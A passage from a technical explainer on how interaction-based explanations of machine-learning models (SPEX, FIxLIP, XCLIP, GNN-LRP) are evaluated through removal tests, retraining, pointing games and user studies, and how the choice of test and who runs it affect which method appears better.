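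R² only measures accuracy on the masks in the test. Banzhaf, Faith-Banzhaf, SPEX and ProxySPEX all learn from random masks much like those, whereas propagation methods use no masked inputs. A propagation method's scores can therefore describe the route of relevance correctly and still predict masked outputs badly. A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate near the complete input, which users usually care about most, because a typical test mask hides half the words.

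### Removing the most important features

Removal tests stay closer to the complete input at first. The researcher ranks the features by importance, removes them from the top down and records the output. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. In image classification, the test is known as pixel-flipping or deletion. The reverse test, insertion, starts from the baseline and restores the most important features first. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version with just two measurements. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features.

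A ranking of single features can be misleading if two of them are redundant. Suppose the earlier model, which outputs 4 for "superb", "excellent" or both, also adds 3 for "fun". For a review with all three words, the model outputs 7, and the Shapley values are 2 for "superb", 2 for "excellent" and 3 for "fun". The dividends are 4 for "superb", 4 for "excellent", 3 for "fun" and −4 for the pair "superb" and "excellent".

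| Words removed | Remaining output according to Shapley values | According to dividends | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fun" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "superb" | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| "fun" and "superb" | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "superb" and "excellent" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If you remove two words in the order the heatmap ranks them, you remove "fun" and one of the others, which leaves an output of 4. Removing "superb" and "excellent" would leave 3. Changing the scores doesn't solve the problem, because no ranking of the words can show both that "fun" is the best single word to remove and that the best pair doesn't include it.

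Whether this counts against the heatmap depends on the rules of the test. If words must be removed one at a time in a fixed order, the heatmap's order gives outputs of 4, 4 and 0, and no other order has a smaller total. An explanation with interactions does better only if it can choose a new set of words to remove for each number of words removed, which gives 4, 3 and 0.

Kang and colleagues' removal test allows this. For every number r, each method selects the r features whose removal should change the output most according to its surrogate, and the score is

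change(r) = |f(all features) − f(all but the r selected)| / |f(all features)|

On inputs with 32–63 features, SPEX did about as well on film reviews as the methods that score pairs, and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, where methods that list all pairs were too slow, it did better than the single-feature methods. Butler and colleagues report that the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than those selected by single-feature methods. With the same number of masks, SPEX did better than the LASSO only on the film reviews.

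The formula takes absolute values, so raising the output counts as much as lowering it. The test therefore measures how well a method finds influential features, without checking whether they supported the prediction.

A small experiment tested an explanation by removing part of the prompt. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model had to judge whether "You should not pull the lever" was true, and it answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's closing remark, which said that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. SHAP gave its most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever" but positive scores to the words around them. Removing the remark raised accuracy to 20.8%, consistent with SPEX's scores. This is a success for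 SPEX, but on only one prompt, and many of the negative scores were for single words rather than interactions.

### Removal tests for queries and pixel sets

The usefulness of a removal test for evaluating Symbolic XAI, the query framework of Schnake and colleagues, depends on how the scores are computed. If they come from a masking table and occlusion weights, the relevance of ¬"not" is the model's output after "not" is removed, which is also what the test records. The same holds for larger sets of words. Choosing words with such queries would therefore mean choosing them by the quantity the test measures, and a low area under the curve would show only that a search over masked outputs can find low outputs.

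A low area would be much more interesting if the table came from a propagation method such as LRP, which BIFOLD says its team extended to create Symbolic XAI. Propagation scores come from the complete sentence, so the removals would be a new test. A removal score for Symbolic XAI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which table the queries used.

*H-Sets* reports sparser and more faithful explanations than existing interaction-based methods on ImageNet photographs and bird pictures, with four types of network. However, it combines the scores of its pixel sets into one map before displaying them, so the results can show that looking for interactions leads to a better heatmap, but not that the scores of the individual sets are faithful.

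### What removal scores depend on

A method can search directly for a good removal curve. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite earlier work that found removal orders that changed the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model works. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a feature-ranking method that explicitly optimizes the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. It evaluates the results with two ways of altering the image, because the choice affects the scores. Such a ranking would be a useful control for interaction methods. If it does as well as an explanation with interactions, the interactions weren't needed for that test.

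*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) lists further choices that can change the outcome, such as the replacement values, how the image is divided into regions and the order of removal. It treats these metrics as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of quality.

Some methods also have an advantage because they define a contribution the same way the test does. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,744 explanations of models for skin images and credit records. Integrated gradients and a SHAP variant, which compare the input with a baseline, did well on the removal test. The plain gradient did little better than random scores, even on linear models, where it describes the effect of small changes perfectly.

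The linear model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs −1 at the input (1, −2). The gradient gives x₂ a score of 2, correctly indicating that raising x₂ raises the output. But removing x₂ means changing it from −2 to 0, which raises the output to 3. The test counts the score as a mistake because removing a feature with a positive score is supposed to lower the output. Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by reversing the sign of the change in output whenever the feature moves in the opposite direction to its score. Both versions of the test are legitimate, but they suit different definitions of importance. Interaction scores have the same problem, since a dividend, a second derivative and the relevance of a walk measure different things about the same pair.

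Other tests remove more or less of a feature depending on its score. These tests remove more information when a method gives high scores to most of the text than when it gives high scores to only a few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can make comparisons unfair, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss of information. The adjusted curves also help distinguish methods that find a few sufficient words from those that find all the relevant evidence. An interaction method that selects whole groups needs the same control, because removing a group of five words takes out more text than removing a single word.

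*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties of a good heatmap. It should be stable, meaning free of noise irrelevant to the prediction, and sensitive to the target, meaning that different outputs get different explanations. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score is as stable as possible but useless. In experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, pixel-flipping only partially captured the tradeoff between these properties.

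Maeß and colleagues prove that, for LRP, a larger γ tightens an upper limit on how much the explanation can amplify noise. A method can therefore improve its removal curve by reducing noise, without finding any interactions. A comparison between Symbolic XAI and LRP would be cleanest if both used the same propagation rules with the same γ.

### Retraining after removal

Masked inputs can mislead a model that never saw any during training, and one way to avoid this is to retrain the model. The best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-scoring features from every example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the explanations found the important features, accuracy should fall sharply. In the original study, many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings.

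Cai and colleagues argue that much of this failure comes from the test. A new model can learn from any remaining information, including information the original model ignored. If someone removes "superb" from all the reviews, the new model can learn to use "excellent" instead, so accuracy hardly changes even if the original explanation was correct.

Features with negative scores cause a further problem because they are removed last. In a classifier with many classes, a feature gets a negative score if it supports other classes more strongly than the one being explained. For example, a patch of fabric could raise the internal score of "kite" by 1 but that of "parachute" by 2, which can lower the probability of "kite". The patch remains after all the high-scoring features are removed, so the new model can use it to recognise kites.

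Cai and colleagues illustrate this with integrated gradients and a photograph of a kite. After they removed 90% of the features, the remaining ones still overlapped with the kite. When they instead kept the highest-scoring features and retrained, accuracy was over 20% higher, so the explanations had found useful features after all. When they removed features by the absolute value of their scores, accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal, as expected if the explanations are informative.

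Their preferred test keeps the top features and retrains only the last layer of the original network. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, the test is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

These tests could be extended to interactions by keeping the highest-scoring groups until they fill a fixed share of the input. Full retraining would be a weak test, because the new model can learn different interactions from those the explanation describes. Retraining only the last layer would preserve the interactions computed in earlier layers, so it seems the better choice.

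### Agreement with human-marked evidence

A further kind of test compares the explanation with evidence that people have marked. In HotpotQA, annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the average share of marked sentences in them:

recovery = (1/10) × Σ (marked sentences in the interaction / all sentences in the interaction)

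For example, an interaction between two marked sentences and one unmarked sentence contributes 2/3 to the sum. SPEX had a higher recovery rate than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with groups of up to three, whatever the number of training masks. In one 128-sentence text, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that the annotators had marked. The comparison was between interaction methods, so it does not show that interactions recover more evidence than a heatmap.

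It also doesn't measure faithfulness directly. A language model may know the answer from its training data or infer it from a sentence the annotators didn't mark, and an explanation that highlighted the marked sentences would then be wrong about the model. Akter et al. make this argument about brain scans. A heatmap that overlaps more with the tumour locates it better, but the classifier may have based its diagnosis on other features of the image, such as which slice of the brain it shows. For HotpotQA, one could check whether the model relies on the marked sentences by removing them together and recording whether its answer changes.

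## Which family does better when both explain the same model?

Neither family is consistently better. The outcome depends on the test and, in one test, on the number of objects in the caption. Few researchers have directly compared the two families beyond single-feature scores. In every comparison below, the researchers had helped develop one of the competing methods.

The most detailed comparison concerns CLIP, the model described earlier that scores how well a caption fits an image.

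### FIxLIP and XCLIP

Baniecki and colleagues developed FIxLIP, the perturbation method in this comparison. Its main version uses the weighted Banzhaf interactions described earlier, in which each token stays visible with probability p, and fits them to CLIP's similarity scores for masked image–caption pairs. It scores single tokens and pairs of tokens, which can be a word and a patch, two words or two patches. Another version gives Shapley interactions.

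CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so FIxLIP saves computation by encoding each masked version once and then combining every masked image with every masked caption. With 1,000 masked images and 100 masked captions, 1,100 encoder runs give 100,000 similarity scores.

Baniecki and colleagues call the propagation method of Moeller and colleagues XCLIP. It multiplies the integrated gradients of the two encoders and scores only pairs of one word and one patch. Moeller and colleagues usually apply it to the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder instead of the raw input. Each position in that layer already contains information from other positions, so XCLIP's score for a patch is not about that patch alone.

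### The pointing game

To test whether an explanation matches each word with the right object, Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet photographs into one picture, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. The caption named one, two, three or all four of the objects. A positive interaction between a label and its own photograph counts as correct, and so does a negative interaction between a label and another photograph:

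score = (size of the correct interactions) / (size of all word–patch interactions)

Suppose "cat" has a total interaction of 6 with the cat photograph and −1, 2 and −1 with the other three. The absolute values of the correct interactions add up to 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, and those of all four add up to 10, so the score is 0.8.

These are the average scores for the smaller of two CLIP models, ViT-B/32, with 500 inputs per column:

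| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (heatmap from gradients) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (heatmap from masking) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The heatmaps do poorly mostly because of how the test is scored. A heatmap gives each patch a single score, which is the same for every label. If all the scores are positive, a patch of the cat photograph counts as correct for "cat" but wrong for every other label in the caption. Even a perfect heatmap then can't score more than 1/2 with two labels, 1/3 with three or 1/4 with four, and Grad-ECLIP is close to these limits. Shapley values probably exceed them because some are negative, and a negative value counts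 as correct for the labels of other photographs. The test therefore confirms that a heatmap can't match words with objects, but it doesn't show that the heatmap is wrong about which patches matter.

FIxLIP did better than XCLIP with one object (0.83 against 0.73), and XCLIP did better with two or more. XCLIP's results with one object also varied more between inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.10 for FIxLIP with Shapley interactions. The pattern was the same on the larger ViT-B/16 model, where the best version of FIxLIP scored 0.81 with either one or four objects, while XCLIP scored 0.73 with one and 0.87 with four. Baniecki and colleagues say XCLIP led because it specialises in interactions between words and patches, which are the only ones the game counts.

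As with the marked sentences in HotpotQA, agreement with what people expect doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. For one photograph, FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between the token "doll" and a patch that showed the word "dollar". If CLIP matched the two because of their spelling, this explanation is correct, but a pointing game would still count it as wrong if the patch lay outside the doll.

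### Removing words and patches together

FIxLIP won the insertion and deletion test, which compares explanations with the model's output. For every number of tokens k, each method chose the k words and patches that it predicted would give the highest similarity, and the k that it predicted would give the lowest. CLIP then scored both sets:

area = Σ [f(set predicted highest) − f(set predicted lowest)], summed over all k

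A random choice scores 0 on average. The test used the 1,000 image–caption pairs from MS COCO with the highest CLIP similarity, so the results may not apply to captions that fit their images badly. Unlike the gradient methods, FIxLIP also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity.

Baniecki and colleagues think that XCLIP did badly because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within the image or within the caption. An invented example shows how the second omission can matter. Patches A and B both show a dog's face, patch C shows its tail, and the caption contains "dog". The similarity is 2 if the word and at least one face patch are visible, plus 0.8 if the word and the tail are visible.

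| Tokens kept | Actual similarity | XCLIP's prediction | FIxLIP's prediction, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", A, B | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| "dog", A, C | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.55 |

XCLIP divides the 2 equally between the two face patches, so it predicts that keeping both is better than keeping one face patch and the tail. FIxLIP gives the pair A and B a score of −1 because the patches are redundant, so it chooses the right set. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. One test would be to remove the same terms from FIxLIP and see whether its advantage disappears.

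FIxLIP did better with p = 0.7 when at most half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more than half was missing. It became less faithful on larger inputs. The insertion and deletion results for ViT-B/16 exclude XCLIP because it ran out of memory on captions of more than 24 tokens.

### The comparison in the XCLIP paper

Moeller and colleagues tested XCLIP against another perturbation method, InteractionLIME, which extends LIME to pairs of inputs. It masks the image and the caption and fits a surrogate with one weight for each word-patch combination.

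They removed the highest-scoring image patches or caption tokens, leaving the other input complete, and measured the area under the similarity curve. They also restored the features in the same order. The first model in the table was trained on the LAION collection of web images and fine-tuned on COCO captions, and the second is OpenAI's original CLIP.

| Model and test | XCLIP | InteractionLIME | Random order |
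|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, removing patches (lower is better) | 65.94 | 83.43 | 85.04 |
| LAION, restoring patches (higher is better) | 113.35 | 86.48 | 85.18 |
| LAION, removing caption tokens (lower is better) | 4.32 | 4.05 | 7.52 |
| LAION, restoring caption tokens (higher is better) | 9.26 | 9.89 | 7.47 |
| OpenAI, removing patches (lower is better) | 16.33 | 20.25 | 20.47 |
| OpenAI, restoring patches (higher is better) | 24.43 | 20.58 | 20.47 |
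| OpenAI, removing caption tokens (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| OpenAI, restoring caption tokens (higher is better) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

XCLIP did far better on patches, where InteractionLIME was hardly better than chance. On caption tokens, InteractionLIME did better for the LAION model, and the two were almost equal for the OpenAI model.

Moeller and colleagues suspect that InteractionLIME had too few samples for the images. A caption has about 10 tokens and an image about 200 patches, so they had to fit about 2,000 weights to 1,000 masked pairs. They also had to write their own version of InteractionLIME because its code wasn't available, and found it sensitive to its settings. The result is therefore weak evidence against perturbation methods in general. FIxLIP fits a similar number of terms for a short caption and a small CLIP model, but uses about two million similarity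 scores.

XCLIP does well on patches here but badly in Baniecki and colleagues' test, possibly because the two tests are designed differently. When the caption stays complete, XCLIP's scores for each patch can be summed over all the words to give an ordinary ranking of patches. Baniecki and colleagues' test removes words and patches together, so the method has to predict what happens when a patch remains but its matching words are gone.

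Moeller and colleagues also checked whether the explanation for a word such as "clock" pointed to the clock in the photograph. For OpenAI's model on COCO, a median of 72.3% of XCLIP's positive attribution lay inside the box annotators had drawn around the object, compared with 27.9% for InteractionLIME. The highest-scoring patch was inside the box in 79.0% of cases for XCLIP and 34.9% for InteractionLIME.

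These percentages depend on the model as well as the explanation method. XCLIP's median for the LAION model rose from 49.4% before fine-tuning to 71.1% afterwards. Moeller and colleagues interpret this as the model getting better at connecting words with objects. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that it correctly describes a model that confuses objects with their surroundings.

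Differences within a family can be as large as those between families. Interaction-CAM is also a gradient method, and Moeller and colleagues show that it is the same as XCLIP with one integration step and references set to zero. Its median for OpenAI's model was 38.6%, much closer to InteractionLIME's than to XCLIP's. In their patch-removal test on the LAION model, Interaction-CAM scored 91.39, worse than removing patches in random order.

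### What each explanation of CLIP costs

| Method | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | About 1 second |
| XCLIP | 50 integration steps in each encoder, with one backward pass per embedding dimension at each step |
| InteractionLIME | 1,000 masked image–caption pairs |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 2¹⁷ = 131,072 similarity scores |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions | 2²¹ = 2,097,152 similarity scores |

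FIxLIP's two million scores require far fewer encoder runs. For an image of 49 patches and a caption of 12 tokens, the default settings mask the image about 5,900 times and the caption 355 times, then score combinations of the two. Combining masks made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster. Baniecki and colleagues don't use this shortcut for Shapley interactions because nobody knows whether the Shapley weights can be separated into image and caption parts. They chose the smaller number of scores for the Shapley version so that both versions would take about the same time.

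XCLIP needs no masks, but it takes more computation than a heatmap. CLIP's base models have 512 embedding dimensions, so 50 steps require 25,600 backward passes per encoder. Each pass is short because it covers only the last layers, and a graphics processor can run many at once. Applying XCLIP to the raw input would take much more computation.

On larger models, FIxLIP has to leave out most pairs. It can score single tokens first and keep only the 72 highest-scoring ones, which reduces 25,425 pairs to 2,556. This can miss an interaction between tokens whose effects mostly cancel out in their single scores. Alternatively, it can fit only pairs of one word and one patch, as Baniecki and colleagues did for the pointing game on larger models. This leaves out interactions within the image and within the caption, as XCLIP does.

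### Earlier results on graph networks

Researchers compared the two families on graph networks between 2020 and 2022. These results are too old to show which current method is best, but they also show that which family does better depends on the test.

GNNExplainer, a perturbation method, learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each edge of the graph. It adjusts the mask to maximize the model's output on the masked graph, and the final values show which edges matter. Schnake and colleagues compared it with GNN-LRP, which scores walks through the network. They used each method to predict the output for parts of a graph by adding up the scores of the edges or walks inside each part.

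One task was to add nodes to an empty graph so that the output rose as quickly as possible, and the other was to remove nodes from the full graph while changing the output as little as possible. Each number is an average over the whole sequence of added or removed nodes.

| Network | Adding nodes (higher is better): GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Removing nodes (lower is better): GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer |
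|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, GCN | 2.72 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.10 |
| Synthetic graphs, GIN | 3.92 | 3.81 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic graphs, spectral network | 2.29 | 1.30 | 2.22 | 2.61 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 20.05 | 20.23 | 20.12 | 20.37 |
| SchNet, energy of molecules | 10.47 | 10.41 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| SchNet, dipole moment of molecules | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

GNN-LRP did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a small margin. The exception was adding words in the sentiment task, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23 and GNN-LRP 20.05. On that task, an LRP heatmap of single words scored 19.58 and a random order 15.27. The two methods' scores were therefore closer to each other than to the heatmap's. But when nodes were added to the spectral network, the LRP heatmap scored 1.39, slightly better than GNNExplainer's 1.30.

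Schnake and colleagues add or remove one node at a time, choosing whichever looks best at each step. They point out that this can underestimate higher-order methods, because two nodes that matter only together may never look like good choices on their own.

Xiong and colleagues later tested the faster version, sGNN-LRP, on molecules and sentences. It did better than GNNExplainer and two kinds of heatmap in 6 of 8 cases, and was much faster than GNNExplainer. These results use the best value of α for every method, where α is the factor that reduces a walk's relevance for each step outside the chosen set. They picked those values from the test results and left a procedure for choosing α in advance to future work, so a user may not get equally good results.

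SubgraphX, another perturbation method, searches for an important part of the graph, using Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible parts and Shapley values to score them. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, reports a fidelity of 0.55 in one experiment, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer. Fidelity measures how important the selected part is to the model's prediction. Both methods are perturbation-based, so this comparison can't show which family is better.

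*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, included GNN-LRP. SubgraphX "significantly and consistently" outperformed all other methods, and GNN-LRP and its simpler gradient version generally ranked next. Schnake and colleagues found the opposite order for the two families, but they used a different perturbation method and a different test. The survey compared how well methods select a part of the graph of a given size, which is what SubgraphX searches for. GNN-LRP scores walks, which first have to be converted into such a selection.

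Perturbation methods can also score walks. *FlowX* (2022) treats each walk, which it calls a message flow, as a player in a cooperative game and gives it a score modelled on the Shapley value. It estimates these scores from samples because even the earlier example, with two nodes and two layers, has 8 walks and therefore 256 sets of walks. Comparing *FlowX* with GNN-LRP would be a fairer test of the two families than comparing walks with edges or subgraphs, because both methods score walks.

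### How much depends on who chose the test

Authors choose the tests, the competing methods and their settings, and they usually know their own method best. The developers' own method had the best overall results in nearly every comparison:

| Who ran the comparison | Test | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Baniecki and colleagues (FIxLIP) | Pointing game, one object | FIxLIP |
| | Pointing game, two to four objects | XCLIP |
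| | Removing words and patches together | FIxLIP |
| Moeller and colleagues (XCLIP) | Removing or restoring patches | XCLIP |
| | Removing or restoring caption tokens | InteractionLIME for one model, almost equal for the other |
| | Locating objects | XCLIP |
| Schnake and colleagues (GNN-LRP) | Adding or removing nodes | GNN-LRP in 11 of 12 cases |
| Xiong and colleagues (sGNN-LRP) | Adding or removing nodes | sGNN-LRP in 6 of 8 cases |
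| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (shares three authors with SubgraphX) | Fidelity of a selected part | SubgraphX |

Results that go against a paper's own method are the most credible, since its authors had no reason to favour them. These are XCLIP's 0.92 in the pointing game, InteractionLIME's lead on the LAION captions and GNNExplainer's 20.23 on sentiment. They support propagation for matching words with objects when a caption names several objects and, more modestly, perturbation for ranking words.

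Moeller and colleagues also describe a test that would suit a neutral comparison, because it doesn't depend on masks or annotated boxes and neither XCLIP nor FIxLIP was designed for it. They replaced one object in a caption with another plausible one, so that the caption was still natural but no longer fitted the image. In 100 hand-annotated image–caption pairs from COCO, CLIP's similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and XCLIP's score for the object and its place in the image also fell in 95.2%. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, CLIP's similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and XCLIP's score in 74.1%. Running FIxLIP on the same captions would show whether its scores follow such changes more closely than XCLIP's.

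## Do people understand a model better with these explanations than with heatmaps?

These explanations sometimes help people understand a model better than heatmaps do, but the evidence is limited. In two small studies, people who saw interactions between features did better on a task about the model than people who saw only single-feature scores. In a more carefully controlled study, rules had no clear advantage. The newest user studies of concept-based explanations mostly compare them with each other, so they can't establish whether they work better than heatmaps.

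Faithfulness tests don't measure how well people understand a model, because no people take part in them. A surrogate with 200 interaction terms may predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still be too long for anyone to use.

### Four ways to measure understanding

The most direct measure of understanding is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as how well people can predict a model's outputs when they have its explanations. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output, and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

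Participants usually predict a class, not a number, so they can do well without knowing about interactions. In the earlier example, the model scores "not very good" as slightly positive. To predict the class of "not good", participants can add the two words' Shapley values, −2.5 and 2. The sum is −0.5, so they correctly expect a negative class, although the real output is −2. Interactions matter in such a test only when they change the predicted class. For instance, the earlier LRP heatmap for "That was not bad" could make people expect "That was bad" to be positive too.

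Researchers can also test whether people spot a bias or an error, such as a classifier's reliance on a watermark. The researchers must already know the fault to mark the answers. Or they can show people explanations of two models and ask which model will work better on new data. An explanation showing that the newsgroup classifier relied on the words "Posting" and "Host" should make people less likely to choose it, despite its high accuracy. None of the studies below had participants choose between models.

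Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants say how clear or useful they find an explanation, or how confident they feel after reading it.

Some researchers replace human participants with a language model that predicts the explained model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such simulators can make their predictions without using the explanations, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The results below all come from human participants.

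### Why good ratings need not mean better predictions

Suppose a model calls a film review containing the word "superb" positive. Most people would have predicted that without an explanation. Highlighting "superb" looks sensible and will probably get a high rating, but it can't improve a prediction that was already right. An explanation that highlights "Host" in a post about religion may get a low rating because it looks like nonsense, even though it would change what people expect the model to do.

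Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants to rate explanations and to predict the model's outputs. Their composite display combined four explanations of the same prediction: LIME scores, an anchor, a similar prototype and a set of changes that would flip the prediction. Participants rated it among the best in quality, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Across the methods, ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped participants work out the model's output for a changed input (counterfactual simulation).

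### Rules against single-feature scores

Hase and Bansal also compared LIME, which scores single features, with Anchors, which gives a rule. Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

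1. Study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the output for the new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for altered inputs before and after they saw explanations of the originals.

The design rules out several ways to score well without understanding the model. The explained examples were separate from the test inputs, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The researchers also used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who judges every review correctly will predict its output 90% of the time. On the balanced inputs, the same person scores only 50%.

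Before the explanations, participants averaged 62.67% on the reviews and 70.74% on the income records. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows and the last two rows group the same answers differently.

| Answers | LIME | Anchors | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +3.80 ± 11.09 |
| Income records | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |
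| Forward simulation | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | −2.07 ± 8.51 |
| Counterfactual simulation | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on the income records has an interval that excludes zero. It was 6.2 points larger than the gain from Anchors, but that difference is uncertain by about ±12 points, so the study doesn't show that single-feature scores are better than rules either.

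Prototypes also produced a significant gain of 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation. However, the prototype explanations came from a separate model that classifies inputs by their similarity to learned examples, and that model may be easier to predict. The study also made 20 comparisons, covering five methods and four groupings, so about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no explanation helped.

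The intervals are wide because the study divided 39 tests (some students took part twice) among ten combinations of method and data, or about four tests each. Some of the gains may come from practice, since everyone studied the examples a second time and no control group did so without explanations. Practice affects all the methods alike, so it matters less for comparing LIME with Anchors.

Anchors may be at a disadvantage when people have to predict every output, because an anchor applies to only a small share of inputs and often doesn't cover the next one. According to Hase and Bansal, the user test in the original Anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) neither required a prediction for every input nor balanced the model's right and wrong outputs. If people may skip inputs, they can answer only where the rule applies, which makes a narrow rule look very good. Both designs are reasonable,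 but letting people skip measures whether they can use a rule where it applies, while requiring an answer every time measures how well they can predict the model in general.

### Interactions against single-feature scores

In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of showing people interactions as well as single-feature scores. They used models that combine different types of input, such as a photograph and a question about it. They measured the interaction between, for example, a word and a region of the image with a second derivative.

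Three people saw only the single-feature scores, and each further group of three saw one more type of information. Everyone predicted the model's output for 20 inputs per dataset. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| What people saw | Questions about images | Film genres | Sentiment in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature scores | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| + interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
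| + what activates the most important neurons in this input | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| + other inputs that activate those neurons | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| + the neurons' weights in the prediction | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

People gave more correct answers with interactions on all three datasets, but each percentage is based on only 60 answers. The gain was six correct answers for images, about two for film genres and three for sentiment.

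The first of these is the most convincing. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that all three people without interactions got 11 of 20 right, while those with interactions got 12, 13 and 14. If interactions made no difference, a random division of the six people would still put the three best in the interaction group one time in 20. The other two datasets add less evidence than they seem to, because the study had only 15 participants in these five groups. The same three people in each group apparently worked on all three datasets, so one capable person could have raised all three results.

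Liang and colleagues later tested the full display on 100 inputs for questions about images, and people got 80% right. This makes it less likely that the 20 inputs were unusual, but the comparison between single-feature scores and interactions is no more certain.

Unlike in Hase and Bansal's work, participants in this study saw an explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict. Such an explanation can reveal the answer without teaching people how the model works, and a longer explanation has more chances to reveal it. This may partly explain the perfect scores on sentiment.

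Baniecki and colleagues cite this work as showing that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex models of this type. The data are consistent with a modest benefit but don't support such a strong claim. On all three datasets, the later additions about neurons and examples raised accuracy more than the interactions did. Baniecki and colleagues list the usability of their own method, FIxLIP, as future research.

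The other comparison is in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020). Their method, Taylor-CAM, extends the gradient-based heatmap Grad-CAM to pairs of image regions by measuring how much a change in one region would change the importance of another.

The network in the study answered questions about simple pictures of six coloured shapes. Each question named one shape and asked which other shape was closest to it, which was furthest from it, or how many had the same form. Ten participants saw only explanations and had to guess the named shape and the type of question.

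| Type of question guessed correctly (%) | Grad-CAM (heatmap) | GLIDER (pairs) | Taylor-CAM (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest shape | 44 | 38.9 | 76 |
| Furthest shape | 14 | 38.9 | 55 |
| Number with the same form | 30 | 23.8 | 48.3 |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. People did better than that with Taylor-CAM on every type of question, while their averages with Grad-CAM and GLIDER were both close to chance. They found it harder to guess which of the six shapes the question named. Averaged over the colours, they were right about 31% of the time with Taylor-CAM, 18% with GLIDER and 16% with Grad-CAM, compared with 17% for random guessing.

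GLIDER's results show that displaying pairs isn't enough. The pairs also have to be the right ones.

A further result suggests the display matters too. In a separate check on 20 images per question type, Grad-CAM's two strongest regions included the correct pair for half of the "furthest" questions, and Taylor-CAM's strongest pair was correct for 55%. Yet people recognised the question type only 14% of the time with Grad-CAM. Much of the information was apparently in the heatmap, but viewers couldn't tell which regions belonged together. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different images.

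The task favours pairs because every question concerned a relation between shapes. People also had to recover part of the network's input, not predict its output. Someone can work out that the question was about the closest shape without knowing when the network gets such questions wrong.

### Can people recognise the concepts?

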